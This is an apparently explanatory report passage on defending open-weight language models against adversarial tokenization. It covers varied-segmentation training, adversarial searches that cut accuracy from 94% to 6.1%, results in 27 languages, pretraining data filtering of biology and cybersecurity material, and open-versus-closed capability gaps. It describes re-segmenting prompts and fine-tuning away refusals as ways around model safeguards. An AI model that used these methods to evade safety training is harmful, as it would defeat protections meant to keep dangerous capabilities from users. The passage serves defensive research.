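Once a model runs on someone else's computer, only a defence built into its weights can work. One candidate is to train the model on many segmentations of the same text, so that it learns to treat them alike. Steger and colleagues compared three ways of producing the segmentations.

The first method, an existing one called StochasTok, picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same text, and repeats. It can't produce every valid segmentation. For example, [re, vol, ution] is a valid segmentation of "revolution", but StochasTok would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. The researchers therefore wrote two more methods. One uses StochasTok's procedure to decide how many times to split each token, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split it that many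 times. The other chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of the whole text that are the same distance from the canonical one.

Researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 multiple-choice puzzles about letters, each split into tokens in ten random ways. In a typical puzzle, the model had to pick which of four words ends in "o".

| Segmentations used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on canonical questions | Change on randomly split questions |
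|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| Even choice within each token | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| Even choice over the whole text | 93.8 | −4.8 |

*Results for Llama 1B, in per cent, with one extra split for every ten tokens in training.*

When the researchers trained with one extra split per token, the last method made the model 2.8 points better on randomly split questions than on canonical ones. This is probably because shorter tokens make it easier to see which letters a word contains, which helps with the puzzles. The same training might help less on questions that don't involve spelling.

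Steger and colleagues also used the search method of Geh and colleagues to look for the most damaging segmentations. The accuracy of the model trained only on canonical text fell from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. The model trained with an even choice over the whole text was much harder to mislead, but its accuracy still fell to 69.6%, losing about a quarter of its correct answers.

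A version of the idea that needs no further training puts ten solved examples with varied segmentations in the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on randomly split letter puzzles from 70.3% to about 81%, but by less than five points on each of six general benchmarks. This method can't protect an open model from the person running it, who can leave the examples out.

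The researchers also give a mathematical argument for a simplified one-layer model. If an attacker makes at most k changes to the tokens, the output can move by at most a constant times √k, so allowing four times as many changes doubles the bound. The proof assumes each change swaps one token for another in the same position. But splitting a token also lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token, so the bound doesn't clearly cover the attack it is meant to describe.

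### What varied training costs

Fine-tuning on varied segmentations lowered accuracy on ordinary questions little, if at all, and the model needs no extra compute to run afterwards. But the training text becomes longer in tokens. For example, one extra split for every two tokens makes it 50% longer.

Pretraining this way reduced the model's quality more. Steger and colleagues pretrained a model of only 50 million parameters with one extra split for every two tokens and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Lower perplexity is better.

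| Pretraining | Canonical text | Text with extra splits |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.8 | 474.7 |
| Varied | 53.1 | 30.3 |

*Perplexity on web text, with one extra split for every two tokens in the right-hand column.*

The model trained on varied segmentations was far better at predicting split text but clearly worse at predicting normal text, partly because it had learned to write non-canonical tokens itself and gave them some of its probability. Its accuracy on easy science questions also fell, from 37.8% to 33.0%. A suggested partial remedy for fine-tuning is to vary the segmentation of the questions but keep the answers canonical. A developer would want to know how much performance a much larger model would lose before pretraining one this way.

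None of these experiments measured refusals, so they don't show whether varied training would make a model refuse harmful requests that are split into tokens in unusual ways. Even if it did, a downloader could fine-tune the refusals away.

### Results in 27 languages

A developer who releases a model worldwide also has to consider languages other than English. The July 2026 study by Ghosh and Jyothi found that robustness was uneven across 27 languages, though it covered six benchmarks and measured only task accuracy. Making every character its own token reduced performance by 16.1% for Qwen3 8B, 20.9% for Gemma 3 12B and 41.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, much more than random segmentation did.

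Longer input could have explained some of the damage, but most of the loss remained when one benchmark was repeated using only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. This suggests that the loss came from the position of the cuts rather than their number. Larger models lost somewhat less. On reading comprehension, random segmentation reduced Qwen3 4B's score by 14.6% and Qwen3 14B's by 10.8%.

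Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, almost into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi left these languages out of the main comparison because they allow so few alternative segmentations. An attacker would also have few to choose from. In other languages, an attacker may have many, and safety training that covers only English might not protect against them.

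The researchers also tried varied training, but the results were much weaker than on letter puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, then tested it in all 27 languages.

| Fine-tuning | Canonical questions | Randomly split questions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied segmentations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

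*Average accuracy of Qwen3 8B on science questions in 27 languages, from Ghosh and Jyothi.*

Fine-tuning on the varied copies raised accuracy by three points on split questions, even in languages not used for training, and by 3.5 points on canonical questions. The model therefore remained about as sensitive to segmentation as before. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, but compared with fine-tuning on canonical copies, it mainly prevented that sensitivity from getting worse.

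The results may differ from those on the letter puzzles because Steger and colleagues used about nine times as many training questions, but the task may matter more. A model can learn a general rule for counting letters in split words, while answering science questions requires knowledge that it acquired from canonical text in pretraining. Refusing a harmful request also depends on knowing what the request means, so the science questions are probably the better guide to how varied training would affect refusals.

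### Building safety into pretraining

Geh and colleagues propose making safety part of pretraining because they think refusals learned later don't generalize to enough segmentations. Two of the experiments described here come close to testing this. Steger and colleagues varied the segmentation during pretraining but added no safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) changed what the model learned about a dangerous subject, but they kept the normal tokenization and did not study refusals.

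O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Maini and colleagues filtered harmful and toxic text out of the training data for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They add that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their own pretraining data without saying precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. To test the proposal directly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without safety material in pretraining and compare their refusals over many segmentations.

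### Removing dangerous material before release

As a defence, filtering training data doesn't rely on refusals. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an unusual segmentation can't extract that information from it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on a filtered version. The filter had two stages:

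1. A program searched each document for terms from a list related to biological threats. It kept documents with fewer than two such terms, which was more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed them all.

The two filtering stages together took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

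Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models still resisted better than models protected by training after pretraining. Protections added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, and one that the researchers used for comparison failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

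A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. In the experiment, a second defence blocked this by disrupting the model's internal processing of such material. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can easily look up the information gains less from the model anyway.

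Filtering can remove specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. It would be much harder to remove the ability to write a threatening letter or a convincing scam, because a model can write these using ordinary language skills. Many of the requests used to test refusals need only such skills, so filtering could replace only part of what refusals do.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot applied a similar idea to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as not to arm hackers") reports that before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored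 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points. The filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth, so Moonshot still released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

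The effect may have been small because the filtering came late. Maier says K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed the biology material before training began. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than the biology in their experiment, since a model that can find and fix faults in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

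The two scores don't show how long the reduction would last. Someone with enough hardware could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of data that Moonshot removed. The biology results don't show how well it would resist this, because they come from small models that were never trained on the material. But whatever remains of the reduction applies however a user splits a prompt into tokens, which an access rule can't control once the weights are public.

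### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. If they were years behind closed models, people who wanted dangerous help would have a strong reason to attack the closed ones, and rules for closed APIs would cover most of the risk. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. Other estimates use different tests.

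| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo with earlier closed models | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model | 6 to 7 months |

The third figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the last comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data note by the research group Epoch AI. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the usual gap at six to twelve months. The gap may have shrunk since then, but the methods differ too much to be sure.

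These figures give a rough idea of how long an access rule on a closed model can keep a capability out of reach. If a new closed model can do something dangerous and its provider accepts only text, an attacker may be able to download an open model with a similar overall score three to six months later. That open model may lack the dangerous ability, particularly if its developer has filtered its training data. Hacking skills seem to take longer than most to reach open models, and filtering like Moonshot's could lengthen the delay.

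A few months can still be valuable because software companies can use the time to find and repair flaws before a model that can exploit them is available to everyone. The provider also keeps releasing better models, so its newest one usually has abilities that no open model matches yet. A text-only interface helps protect those abilities, but it doesn't affect what people can do with a model they have already downloaded.
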